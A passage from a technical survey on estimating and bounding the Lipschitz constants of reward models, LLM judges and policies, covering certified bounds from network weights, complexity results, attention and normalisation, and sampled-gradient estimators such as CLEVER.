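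A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. For finite tasks, Gleave and colleagues prove this without a Lipschitz constant. In continuous tasks, an optimal policy may visit only states that random sampling has zero probability of reaching, and two rewards could differ there by any amount without affecting the distance. They rule this out by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, which adds a term proportional to the Lipschitz constant L to the bound. Their theorem takes L from the original rewards, but the proof applies it to rewards in standard form, rescaled to unit size. Only the second version can be right in general, because halving both original rewards halves the loss but would quarter the extra term in the first version.

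*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Reference centring has the same weakness if the reference responses are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### Judges that answer yes or no

Some developers replace the reward model with a language model judge that answers only yes or no to whether a response is acceptable. Its score stays between 0 and 1, so training cannot inflate its scale. The judge may still be stricter on some prompts than on others.

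A judge that always gives its more likely answer scores 1 if its probability of "yes", p, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This score jumps where p crosses 0.5, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant on continuous inputs. The probability itself can be smooth. If z is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", then p = σ(z/T) at temperature T, and the Lipschitz constant of p is at most Lip(z)/(4T).

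When a judge's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a developer can estimate p by asking the judge repeatedly, but with ten answers the standard error can be as high as 0.16. Ratings can also hide differences between responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open models to rate responses from 1 to 5, and the most likely rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of the responses. They instead used the probability-weighted average of the ratings, which can still separate responses with the same most likely rating.

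A guarantee for the average of p doesn't carry over to the share of "yes" answers. If p falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on every input, its average falls by only 0.02, but the share of "yes" answers falls from 100% to 0%. To bound that share, the developer also needs to know how many test cases are close to the threshold. Let L_p be the constant of p over prompts paired with responses, and let W1 be the distance between the old and new distributions of these pairs. If p is more than m away from 0.5 in a test case, the answer can change only if the input moves by more than m/L_p. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction L_p·W1/m of the probability moves that far. For any margin m, the share of "yes" answers therefore changes by at most

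(share of test cases with p within m of 0.5) + L_p·W1/m.

If 5% of test cases have p between 0.3 and 0.7, L_p = 2 and W1 = 0.01, the share of "yes" answers can change by at most 15 percentage points.

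## Upper bounds computed from the network's weights

All these guarantees require knowing L_p for a judge, L_x and L_y for a reward model, or L_π for a policy. Each of these constants describes a neural network, so a developer who wants a certified upper bound has to derive it from the network's weights. For a reward model, a bound on how fast the score changes with the embeddings of the whole text also bounds both L_x and L_y, because changing only the prompt or only the response is a special case of changing the text. Distances in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

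### Multiplying the layers

A simple feedforward network applies a matrix, then an activation function ρ such as ReLU, then another matrix, and so on:

f(x) = M_K ρ(M_{K−1} … ρ(M_1 x)).

Real networks also add a constant vector after each matrix, but it cancels when we compare two inputs. A matrix M multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖M‖, which is the most that M can stretch any vector (its largest singular value). ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is 1. If one function has constant L_1 and the next has constant L_2, a difference of δ in the input is at most L_1·δ after the first and L_2·L_1·δ after both. Repeating this for every layer gives the product bound:

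Lip(f) ≤ ‖M_1‖·‖M_2‖·…·‖M_K‖.

Programs usually estimate ‖M‖ by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by M and then by the transpose of M, rescales it, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most. Each estimate is how much M stretches one particular vector, so it can't exceed ‖M‖. A certified upper bound therefore has to add a margin for the remaining error.

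The product can be much larger than the true constant. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Written as a network, it has two hidden neurons that both receive x and an output that subtracts one from the other. M_1 is the column (1, 1) and M_2 is the row (1, −1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. The bound is too large because M_2's norm measures how much it stretches vectors in the direction (1, −1), while M_1 only produces multiples of (1, 1), which M_2 sends to zero.

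Such errors multiply across layers. If each layer makes the bound twice as large as it should be, the bound for a 30-layer network is too large by a factor of 2^30, or about 10^9.

### AutoLip and SeqLip

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extends the product bound to any function that a program computes in simple steps. Its algorithm, AutoLip, gives the input a constant of 1. It then computes each later step's constant by multiplying the constant of every earlier step that feeds into it by the largest possible partial derivative with respect to that earlier step, and adding the products. For ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω·sin x| with ω > 0, the two terms contribute 1/2 and 1/2 + ω, and their sum, 1 + ω, is the exact constant. For a feedforward ReLU network, AutoLip gives the product bound, which takes only one pass through the network and one spectral norm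 per matrix to compute.

SeqLip, their tighter method for feedforward networks, takes account of how well the directions of successive matrices match. Around any input that isn't at a kink, a ReLU network is linear, with the matrix

M_K D_{K−1} M_{K−1} … D_1 M_1.

Each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every neuron that is on (passing its input through) and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all on/off patterns that real inputs produce. SeqLip instead considers every pattern, including those that no input produces. It splits each inner weight matrix between the two neighbouring activation layers, giving each layer the square roots of the matrix's singular values. It then finds the largest norm over patterns for each activation layer separately, and multiplies these norms to get the bound.

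If a layer has 20 neurons, a computer can try all 2^20 (about a million) on/off patterns. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux search by gradient ascent, and for very large matrices they keep only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can miss the worst case, so the result is no longer a certified upper bound. Where they could compute the exact maximum, gradient ascent came within 1% of it.

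How much SeqLip gains depends on the weights. If each matrix stretches one direction much more than all others, and these directions are random, each activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π. A network with five matrices has four activation layers, so the bound falls by a factor of π^4, or about 97. Trained networks gain less. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a search over a fine grid of inputs finds nearly the true constant:

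| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

Between 4 and 10 layers, the overestimate grows about 2.5-fold with each added layer, while the constant itself rises less than threefold in total. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound is 3.6 × 10^7 and the approximate version of SeqLip gives 5.5 × 10^6. AlexNet's inputs are too large for a grid search, so its true constant is unknown, as it is for larger image networks such as ResNet50, which the next section covers.

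SeqLip gives a bound of 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). That is less than 2 but still above the true value of 0, because the method allows one neuron to be on while the other is off. Both neurons receive the same input, so this never happens.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, considers all layers at once. Compare two inputs, and let z be the resulting change in what a neuron receives and v the change in what it puts out. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and z, which we can write as

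v·(z − v) ≥ 0.

The aim is to find the smallest L for which these inequalities, one per neuron, imply that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. The method multiplies each inequality by its own number λ ≥ 0 and adds the results to the squared change in the output. If the total never exceeds L² times the squared change in the input, L is a valid bound. Both sides are quadratic in the changes, so this condition holds exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest L is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

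For the two-neuron example, increase x by 1 and let v₁ and v₂ be the changes in the neurons' outputs. With both multipliers equal to 2,

(v₁ − v₂)² ≤ (v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₁(1 − v₁) + 2v₂(1 − v₂) = 1 − (1 − v₁ − v₂)² ≤ 1.

This proves that L = 1 is a valid upper bound. The method can't prove a smaller one here, because its inequalities also allow v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. A network with a million neurons would need a matrix with 10^12 entries, and solving time grows even faster than the number of entries. Using one multiplier per layer instead of one per neuron takes less computation but gives a looser bound.

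### Exact search

To get the exact constant, a method has to know which patterns of on and off neurons real inputs can produce. Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between −B and B, the constraints

z ≤ B·a and z ≥ −B·(1 − a)

force a to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. More linear constraints build the gradient from these variables, and a solver looks for the input with the largest gradient norm. This is simplest for metrics whose dual norm is a sum or a maximum of absolute partial derivatives, since the objective can then be linear as well.

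Such solvers use branch-and-bound. They fix one neuron as on or off, which splits the problem in two, and quickly compute an upper bound for each half. If a half's upper bound is below the steepest slope found so far, the solver discards that half; otherwise it splits it again. Some methods split the region of inputs instead of the neurons. A developer who runs out of time can use the largest bound among the remaining subproblems, which is a valid upper bound for the whole problem. In the worst case, though, a network with n neurons leads to 2^n subproblems. This limits exact search to small networks, or to small regions in which most neurons never switch between on and off.

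In the two-neuron example, both neurons are on for x > 0 and both are off for x < 0. The gradient is 0 in both regions, so exact search gives the right answer if the formulation handles x = 0 correctly. At that point the constraints accept either value of a for each neuron, and a solver that treats one as on and the other as off will report a slope of 1.

### How hard the problem is in general

Scaman and Virmaux prove that no shortcut works for all networks, unless P = NP. Given the weights of a two-layer ReLU network (one hidden layer) and a number ℓ, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network's Lipschitz constant is at most ℓ. We can see why from networks of the form

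f(x) = ReLU(h_1·x) + … + ReLU(h_n·x),

where no h_i is a combination of the others. Every pattern of on and off neurons then occurs for some x, and the gradient is the sum of the vectors h_i whose neurons are on. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors can produce. With 50 vectors there are about 10^15 subsets.

The choice of metric matters here too. When distance is the sum of the coordinate changes, the constant is the largest absolute partial derivative. For each coordinate, this requires only summing the positive and negative entries separately and taking the total that is larger in absolute value. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this constant takes polynomial time to compute for input-convex networks, a restricted class that includes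 the networks above.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. Froese and colleagues attribute this result to Jordan and Dimakis (2020) and to their own earlier work. It follows from the hardness of deciding whether a two-layer network f ever gives a positive output. If f(0) is positive, the answer is yes. Otherwise, adding a ReLU after the output gives a three-layer network. If f is never positive, this network outputs 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is above 0. An estimate within any constant factor would be 0 only in the first case, so it would show whether f is ever positive.

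The problem stays hard even when the input has few dimensions. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per layer has up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and the obvious algorithm checks each one. For n = 100 and d = 5, that is 10^10 regions with two layers and 10^20 with three. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm for the exact constant can remove d from the exponent of n. With three or more layers, the same is true of approximation. They also show that the exact problem is NP-hard for deep networks even when d is a small fixed number. Two-layer networks do have a randomised approximation algorithm whose running time does not have d in the exponent of n.

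These theorems concern algorithms that must work on every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle. They don't show that a particular trained network's constant is large or hard to find. If a certified upper bound for that network equals its slope at some input, the bound is the exact constant. But training doesn't guarantee that a network is an easy case, and the small networks in the table were trained in the ordinary way.

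### Why attention has no global constant

Most reward models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feedforward networks. An attention layer receives one vector per token, x_1 to x_n, and replaces each x_i with a weighted average of all of them, multiplied by a learned matrix V. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(x_i·A·x_j), where A is another learned matrix. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this kind of attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

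Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, A is a positive number a, and V is 1. If x_i = 0, token i gives equal weight to every token, and its output is their mean. If x_i increases slightly, the weights shift towards the larger numbers. The output changes with x_i at the rate

1/n + a·(variance of x_1, …, x_n).

For a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, this is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. The output stays between −s and s, but token i's attention switches from one end to the other more abruptly as s grows. Since s has no upper limit, one of the factors in the product bound is infinite.

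Limiting the length of the token vectors solves this. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, note that every existing bound for standard attention requires such a limit, and that it is a mild restriction because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. A finite constant may still be huge, as with scores on text. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit value. If every token vector has length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

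√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Most language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The bound for masked attention has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

The bound grows with the square root of the text's length, n. Suppose every token gives all its attention to token 1. If token 1 moves by δ, all n outputs move by δ (taking V as the identity), so the Euclidean distance over the whole sequence is √n·δ. Castin and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless n is extremely large. Another bound doesn't depend on n, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²). In the trained BERT and GPT-2 language models they examined, ‖A‖R² is at least about 100, so this factor is at least about 10^87.

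With ‖A‖R² = 100 and ‖V‖ = 1, the square-root formula gives about 5,500 for a masked head with 1,000 input tokens. Twelve such layers would multiply the product bound by about 10^45. Luo and colleagues show that softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2; an earlier paper had reported 1. Using the old figure in each of 30 attention layers could by itself make a bound about 10^9 times too large.

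Attention is usually less steep than this on real text. Castin and colleagues fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles through BERT and GPT-2, and calculated the local constant of individual attention layers at each passage. It usually grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a layer was about twice as steep on a text 16 times as long, whereas √n growth would make it four times as steep. In a trained GPT-2, though, growth could be faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs had larger token vectors. They also constructed vectors for which the constant grew as √n, but they fed these directly into the attention layer, and there may be no text that produces them.

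The growth with n also depends on the metric. If the distance between two sequences is the largest change in any one token, moving every output by δ counts as a change of δ, and the factor √n disappears.

Kim and colleagues also redesigned attention to have a finite constant for all inputs, by basing the attention weights on the distance between two tokens' vectors instead of their dot product. They tested it on small models that predict text one character at a time, with a fixed learning rate. Its best test loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017 for standard attention (lower is better). Standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the new version still trained at 18. But the new version's bound also grows with the text length n, slightly faster than √n. When they divided each attention layer by an upper bound on its constant, so that it could not increase distances, the models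 needed more layers and reached a loss of 1.029.

### Layer normalisation and residual connections

In practice, layer normalisation limits the length of the token vectors. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Before the scale and offset, every normalised vector has length √d, or about 27.7 for vectors with d = 768 coordinates. The limit R in the attention bound therefore depends only on the learned scale and offset.

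Normalisation contributes its own large factor to the bound, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies differences. Take a vector whose coordinates alternate between 0.001 and −0.001, and another with all the signs reversed. They are nearly identical, but normalisation turns them into vectors of 1s and −1s, which are 1,000 times further apart. Kim and colleagues prove a finite bound for layer normalisation, which is possible because programs add a small number ε to the variance before dividing. This limits the magnification to about 1/√ε, or 316 for a typical ε of 10^−5. A 12-layer transformer with two normalisations per layer therefore gets a factor of 316^24, or about 10^60, although its actual vectors may never have such small standard deviations. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding attention and a simpler form of normalisation together by using their formula with R =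 1. That formula covers only the attention step, so the full bound must still include the normalisation factor.

Transformers also have residual connections, which add the output of each block (an attention layer or a feedforward network) to its input. By the rule for adding functions, the constant of x + block(x) is at most 1 + L_block, where L_block is the block's constant. If every block has a constant of 1, the bound doubles at each connection and reaches about 17 million after 24 of them. This bound is exact if each block returns x, but it can also be too high. If a block returns −x/2, the sum is x/2, which has a constant of 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5.

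One remedy is to replace the sum with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x), where N is the number of residual connections. If each block has a constant of 1, so does the average, whatever the depth. The remedy only partly helps when the blocks have larger constants. With N = 24 and a constant of 10 per block, each connection contributes a factor of 1.375, and these multiply to about 2,100 for the whole network.

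### Language models trained to have a small bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used this remedy to train transformers with a certified bound. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled attention and the activation function, and after every training step reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. They measured distance as the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector, so the bound does not grow with text length.

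The method worked well on small networks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the text characters in Shakespeare's plays. On a standard set of small images, a feedforward network with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619 (both about 45%). The network with the lower bound also stayed accurate under larger adversarial changes.

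The larger models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. With a limit of 1 on every weight matrix, the bound was 10, but the model predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly. An ordinary model without a certified bound reached 39.4%. To match it, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the limit to 16 and train on four times as much text, and the bound rose to 10^264. Models with a limit of 8 reached accuracies of 35% to 37%, with bounds from 10^105 to 10^134. Without any limit on the weights, the modified model failed to train.

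The figure of 10^264 comes from how the bound treats activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Without normalisation, nothing resets their size, so Newhouse and colleagues first calculate how large they could become at each layer. For weight norms of 16, their formulas allow a more than 40-fold increase per layer, to over 10^18 by the last of the 12 layers. The bound for attention grows with the square of this maximum size. But when they ran the model on 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

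This is good evidence that the model operates far from the worst case in the calculation. It doesn't show that the true constant is small, because a function with small values can still be steep. It also doesn't explain all of the excess. If we capped every activation at 160, the model's output on those tokens wouldn't change, but by a rough calculation with the same formulas, the bound would still be around 10^100. This is because the bound multiplies the worst cases of 24 blocks, which may never occur together.

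The method that Newhouse and colleagues used for the models with bounds of 10 and 10^264 enforces its limit on weight norms only approximately. The norms exceeded the limit by around 10%, so a certified bound must use the finished model's actual norms. Their printed formula for the feedforward blocks also divides by the activation function's steepest slope, 1.1289, although the rescaled function already includes this division. Removing the extra division raises the smallest bound by about 6% and makes no practical difference to 10^264.

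These models predict tokens rather than rewards, and the bounds apply to the scores they give to possible next tokens. A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, so the same formulas apply to everything below that layer. The accuracy figures don't carry over, because ranking two responses is a different task from predicting text. A reward model with a bound of 10 might lose more or less accuracy than these models did. Developers also usually build reward models from language models already trained without any limit on their weights. The larger Skywork model in the reWordBench experiments has nearly 200 times as many parameters as the largest model here, and each additional layer adds factors to the product.

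## Estimates from samples, and how optimisation undermines them

A certified bound of 10^264 has no practical use, so many researchers measure slopes instead. They run the network on a sample of inputs, record how fast the score changes, and keep the steepest slope they find. The method works on networks of any size, including transformers with no finite product bound, but the network may be steeper at inputs outside the sample.

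### Gradients and pairs

For a sample of inputs x_1, …, x_n, the two basic estimators are

L_grad = max ‖∇f(x_i)‖, over all i, and

L_pair = max |f(x_i) − f(x_j)| / d(x_i, x_j), over all pairs i ≠ j.

L_pair and L_grad are both lower bounds on the true constant L. L_pair covers only some of the pairs in the definition of L. A gradient norm is the limit of slopes between an input and points approaching it in the steepest direction, so it can't exceed L either. For a reward model, L_grad is a lower bound only on the constant over token embeddings, not on the constant over texts. Adding inputs to the sample can raise either estimate but never lower it.

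*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the two estimators on one small network at eight points in its training. L_pair was between 45% and 74% of L_grad at every point. At the last point, L_grad was 19.4 and L_pair was 8.8.

Slopes between sampled pairs underestimate L partly because the slope between two distant inputs averages the steep and flat stretches along the line between them. The direction of that line also matters. For a linear function of 4,096 coordinates, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single gradient gives L exactly. But the slope between two random inputs is typically only about 1/64 of L, because the line between them rarely points in the steepest direction. Even the steepest of a million independent pairs would reach only about 8% of L.

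Pairs give a better estimate than gradients when the score is flat at the sampled inputs but changes between them. In the earlier number-line example, every sampled gradient is zero, but a pair on opposite sides of the gap has a positive slope. For continuous inputs, a developer can compute both estimates and keep the larger, since neither can exceed L.

### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to infer the true maximum from the pattern of sampled gradients. Their method, CLEVER, estimates how large a change to an image x₀ must be before a classifier gives a different answer. Let g be the margin by which the classifier prefers its current answer to some other class. If g has local Lipschitz constant L within distance R of the image, then no change smaller than

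min(g(x₀)/L, R)

can make the classifier switch to that class, because the margin can't fall to zero over so short a distance. The margin is easy to compute, so the only difficulty is L.

CLEVER draws 1,024 random points within distance R = 5 of the image, keeps the largest gradient norm of g among them, and does this 500 times. It then relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limit, the limit belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has an upper end-point, as gradient norms do. In this family, the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y is

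exp(−((a − y)/b)^c), for y < a.

CLEVER fits a, b and c to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and uses the end-point a as the estimate of L. The end-point has to lie above all 500 maxima, so the estimate is higher than every gradient norm in the sample. Unlike L_grad and L_pair, it can therefore be too high as well as too low.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, which found no significant mismatch for nearly all images. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test compares the fitted curve with the maxima mostly where the maxima lie, while L is the upper end of the distribution, where there may be none. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a ReLU network, because the network's gradient takes only finitely many values. The largest value therefore has positive probability, so the rescaled maximum has no limit of the required kind.

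The sampling also misses most of the region close to the image. A small colour image has 3,072 coordinates, and in a ball of that dimension all but about 4 × 10^−14 of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. Almost every sampled point is therefore at a distance of nearly 5 from the image, while the changes that fool a classifier are often smaller than 1.

Attacks can show that a CLEVER score is too high. If an attack changes the classifier's answer by altering the input by a distance s, the smallest alteration that can do so is at most s, and a score above s must be wrong. Weng and colleagues ran this test on 100 images for each of three large image classifiers. Under Euclidean distance, the stronger attack showed that the score was too high for 0% to 4% of images on two of the networks and for 15% to 25% on the third, Inception-v3, depending on which wrong answer the attack aimed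 for. When they measured distance by the largest change to any coordinate, they found no such errors. Known attacks may not expose every error, so the true error rates may be higher.

They also tested an older method, which fits an extreme-value distribution to slopes between pairs instead of gradients. On one classifier of handwritten digits, its estimates implied that an attack would need an average change of 9.6, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 2.0. CLEVER's average score was 1.2. The older method must have greatly underestimated L, as we would expect if random pairs rarely point in the steepest direction.

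### Masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving one, and gave an example in which the estimate fails completely. Take a network g that is easy to fool, and round its inputs before it sees them:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(255x)/255.

The function h is a staircase with 255 steps per unit. Rounding to this precision makes little difference to an image classifier, so f is about as easy to fool as g. But f is constant on each step, so every sampled gradient is zero with probability 1. CLEVER therefore estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives f the highest robustness score it can.

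Strictly, f has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. Suppose the input is a single number and ramps take up a fraction q of its range. On a ramp, f is about 1/q times as steep as g. With q = 10^−8, the Lipschitz constant of f is about 100 million times that of g, but there is a 99.5% chance that all 512,000 gradients CLEVER samples are zero. Narrower ramps raise the constant further and make CLEVER less likely to detect it.

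This can happen even when nobody builds a staircase on purpose. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid σ(t) rounds to exactly 1 once t is above about 17, and a program that computes the slope as σ(1 − σ) then gets exactly 0. A judge's whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 also form a staircase. Goodfellow adds that CLEVER doesn't detect such cases, so a developer who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the gradients are masked.

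The staircase proves that no number of zero gradients can rule out a large Lipschitz constant. It doesn't show that CLEVER is wrong about ordinary networks; the attacks on Inception-v3 are better evidence of that. L_pair would do somewhat better on the staircase, since two inputs several steps apart give the overall slope of g, though not the much steeper slope of a ramp.

### Evidence that sampled gradients are close to the maximum

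Khromov and Singh are more optimistic about L_grad. They tracked L_grad and the product bound during training on the same networks, and the true constant must lie between the two. In a network with 256 hidden neurons, L_grad grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. In one with 65,536 hidden neurons, L_grad grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold. The usual loss for classifiers favours ever larger outputs, much as the Bradley–Terry loss does for reward models, but the constants also grew under squared-error loss, which does not.

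For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound was already around 10^27 before training and ended up about 40 orders of magnitude above L_grad. Over the last third of training, the fitted curves rise by about 22% for L_grad and about 19-fold for the product bound. The product bound would therefore mislead a developer who used it to judge whether the network was still getting steeper.

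A wide gap doesn't by itself show which end is closer to the truth. Khromov and Singh were interested in the constant on the data and its neighbourhood, which resembles the on-support constant, and they looked for steeper inputs in several ways:

- For a classifier with two inputs and 45 training points, L_grad was 135.8. A search over a million points covering the whole input space found a maximum of 144.2, only 6% higher. The product bound was 389.1.
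- For the small network with 256 hidden neurons, they added test inputs and a million mixtures of pairs of inputs to the sample. The new maximum was still much closer to the original L_grad than to the product bound.
- For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they averaged pairs of images taken from the 1,000 with the steepest gradients. The gradient norms of these mixtures were higher than those of ordinary images, but by less than a factor of 2.
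- For six image classifiers, they altered the training images with an adversarial attack. L_grad changed by between −6% and +5%.

Adding random noise to the inputs of another set of networks made little difference either. The paper's explanation for these results is that a classifier's output changes fastest near the boundary between two classes, and training inputs lie close to that boundary, as the existence of adversarial examples shows.

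The evidence has gaps. Only the two-input search covered the whole space, and such a search is infeasible for a network with thousands of inputs. The other checks used mixtures and alterations of familiar images. Adversarial attacks are designed to find inputs that the network gets wrong, and the gradient need not be largest there. All the networks were image classifiers, and the explanation depends on class boundaries. A reward model has no classes, so there is no obvious reason for its steepest slopes to lie near its training data. Khromov and Singh list language and reinforcement learning as areas still to test.

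Their results do support using L_grad to compare networks. Among the six classifiers, which differed only in width, L_grad was 148 for the narrowest, 756 for one twice as wide and 106 for the widest. This suggests that a larger network can be much smoother than a smaller one trained on the same data. Computing L_grad for a classifier with 1,000 outputs on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes almost as much compute as training the network, so for ResNet50 they used 200,000 images. Reward models have one output, so each gradient takes far less compute.

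### Steep regions that the sample misses

Suppose that one test prompt in 10,000 falls in a region where the score is steep. A sample of 10,000 prompts misses this region with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

A 95% chance of sampling at least one prompt from a region requires about 30,000 prompts if the region's probability is one in 10,000, and about 3 million if it is one in a million.

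The harm from missing the rare region depends on how often users write prompts there. Suppose the score is 0 in the region and 0.9 everywhere else, and the region lies 0.05 from the other prompts. The true constant is then 0.9/0.05 = 18. A sample that misses the region contains only scores of 0.9, so L_grad and L_pair are both 0. If the region stays as rare in use as in testing, the average barely changes and the mistake is harmless. If 10% of users' prompts fall there, W1 is about 0.005 and the average drops by 0.09, which is the largest drop the true constant allows, although the estimates of 0 implied no drop at all.

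After sampling n inputs at random, we can be 95% confident that inputs with steeper gradients than any in the sample have a total probability of at most about 3/n. For 200,000 images, that is about one image in 67,000. This bound doesn't limit how steep those gradients are, and it applies only to the distribution the sample came from. The next section discusses guarantees that use such quantiles instead of the maximum.

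The missed-region calculation is therefore consistent with Khromov and Singh's results, which are good evidence that, for image classifiers, a much larger sample of similar images would not raise L_grad very much. A guarantee about distribution shift needs more than this, because the shift may move probability to the inputs that the sample was least likely to contain.

### Noise in the slope of a policy's average score

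So far, f has been a network whose output we can compute exactly. For the policy-averaged score g_π, a developer has to sample responses, and the sampling errors create false slopes, as they did for the centred score. With a reward variance of 1 and 100 responses per prompt, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.14. If the prompts are 0.01 apart, the error in the slope is

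0.14 / 0.01 ≈ 14.

Taking the maximum makes this worse because it selects the pair with the largest error. Even if g_π is flat, the steepest apparent slope among 1,000 independent pairs would typically be nearly 50. Noise alone can therefore push L_pair above the true constant, so L_pair is no longer a lower estimate.

Reducing the error from 14 to 1 takes 20,000 responses per prompt. Using prompts that are further apart also reduces the error, but it averages out short steep stretches. In the temperature example at T = 0.1, the slope is 50 at the switching point, but the average slope between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 is only 10. The slope between prompts 0.01 apart at the switching point would be about 50, but the rewards there are 0 or 10 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 5 and 100 responses per prompt give an error of 71 in the estimated slope.

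One remedy is to reuse the same random numbers for both prompts, so that the policy usually gives the same response to each and the errors cancel. In this example, the two responses then differ only 5% of the time, and the error falls from 71 to about 22. The benefit is smaller for long texts, because one different token early on can change everything after it.

A developer who has the policy's weights can avoid pairs altogether. The slope of g_π with respect to a prompt's embedding x is

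E[∂r/∂x] + E[(r − g_π)·∂log π/∂x],

where the averages are over the policy's responses. The terms correspond to L_x and L_π. At the switching point of the temperature example, both responses contribute exactly 50 to the second average if g_π is known, so a single response would give the right slope. Real responses have hundreds of tokens, each of which adds its own variation to ∂log π/∂x, so the noise returns. Even without noise, the result is a gradient at one prompt and has all the limitations of L_grad.

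### Slopes measured on image reward models

Direct measurements of reward models are rare. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, measured models that score generated images. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in steps, and at each step it also predicts the finished image. Scoring every prediction takes a lot of compute, so the method scores three per image and interpolates the rest. This works only if similar predictions have similar rewards.

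To check, they used SD-Turbo, a fast image generator, before any training on the reward. They compared every pair of predictions made while generating the same image, 156,800 pairs in total. They rescaled the rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and, for each pair, divided the change in reward by the distance between the predictions in latent space, the compressed representation in which the generator works.

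| Reward model | Mean slope | 99th percentile | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.00027 | 0.00098 | 0.0025 |
| ImageReward | 0.00017 | 0.00094 | 0.0025 |
| HPSv2 | 0.00020 | 0.00073 | 0.0025 |
| PickScore | 0.00024 | 0.00087 | 0.0018 |

Zhang and colleagues call the largest slope an empirical Lipschitz constant and conclude that all such rewards are Lipschitz continuous. Their data can't show this, because any score has a finite Lipschitz constant on a finite set of points.

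Because latent distances are large, even a small Lipschitz constant can allow a large change in reward. SD-Turbo's latent vectors have 16,384 coordinates, so if each has a variance of about 1, the vectors for two unrelated images are about 180 apart. Over that distance, a slope of 0.0025 allows the reward to change by 0.45, almost half its range. At the mean slopes, the change would be only 0.03 to 0.05.

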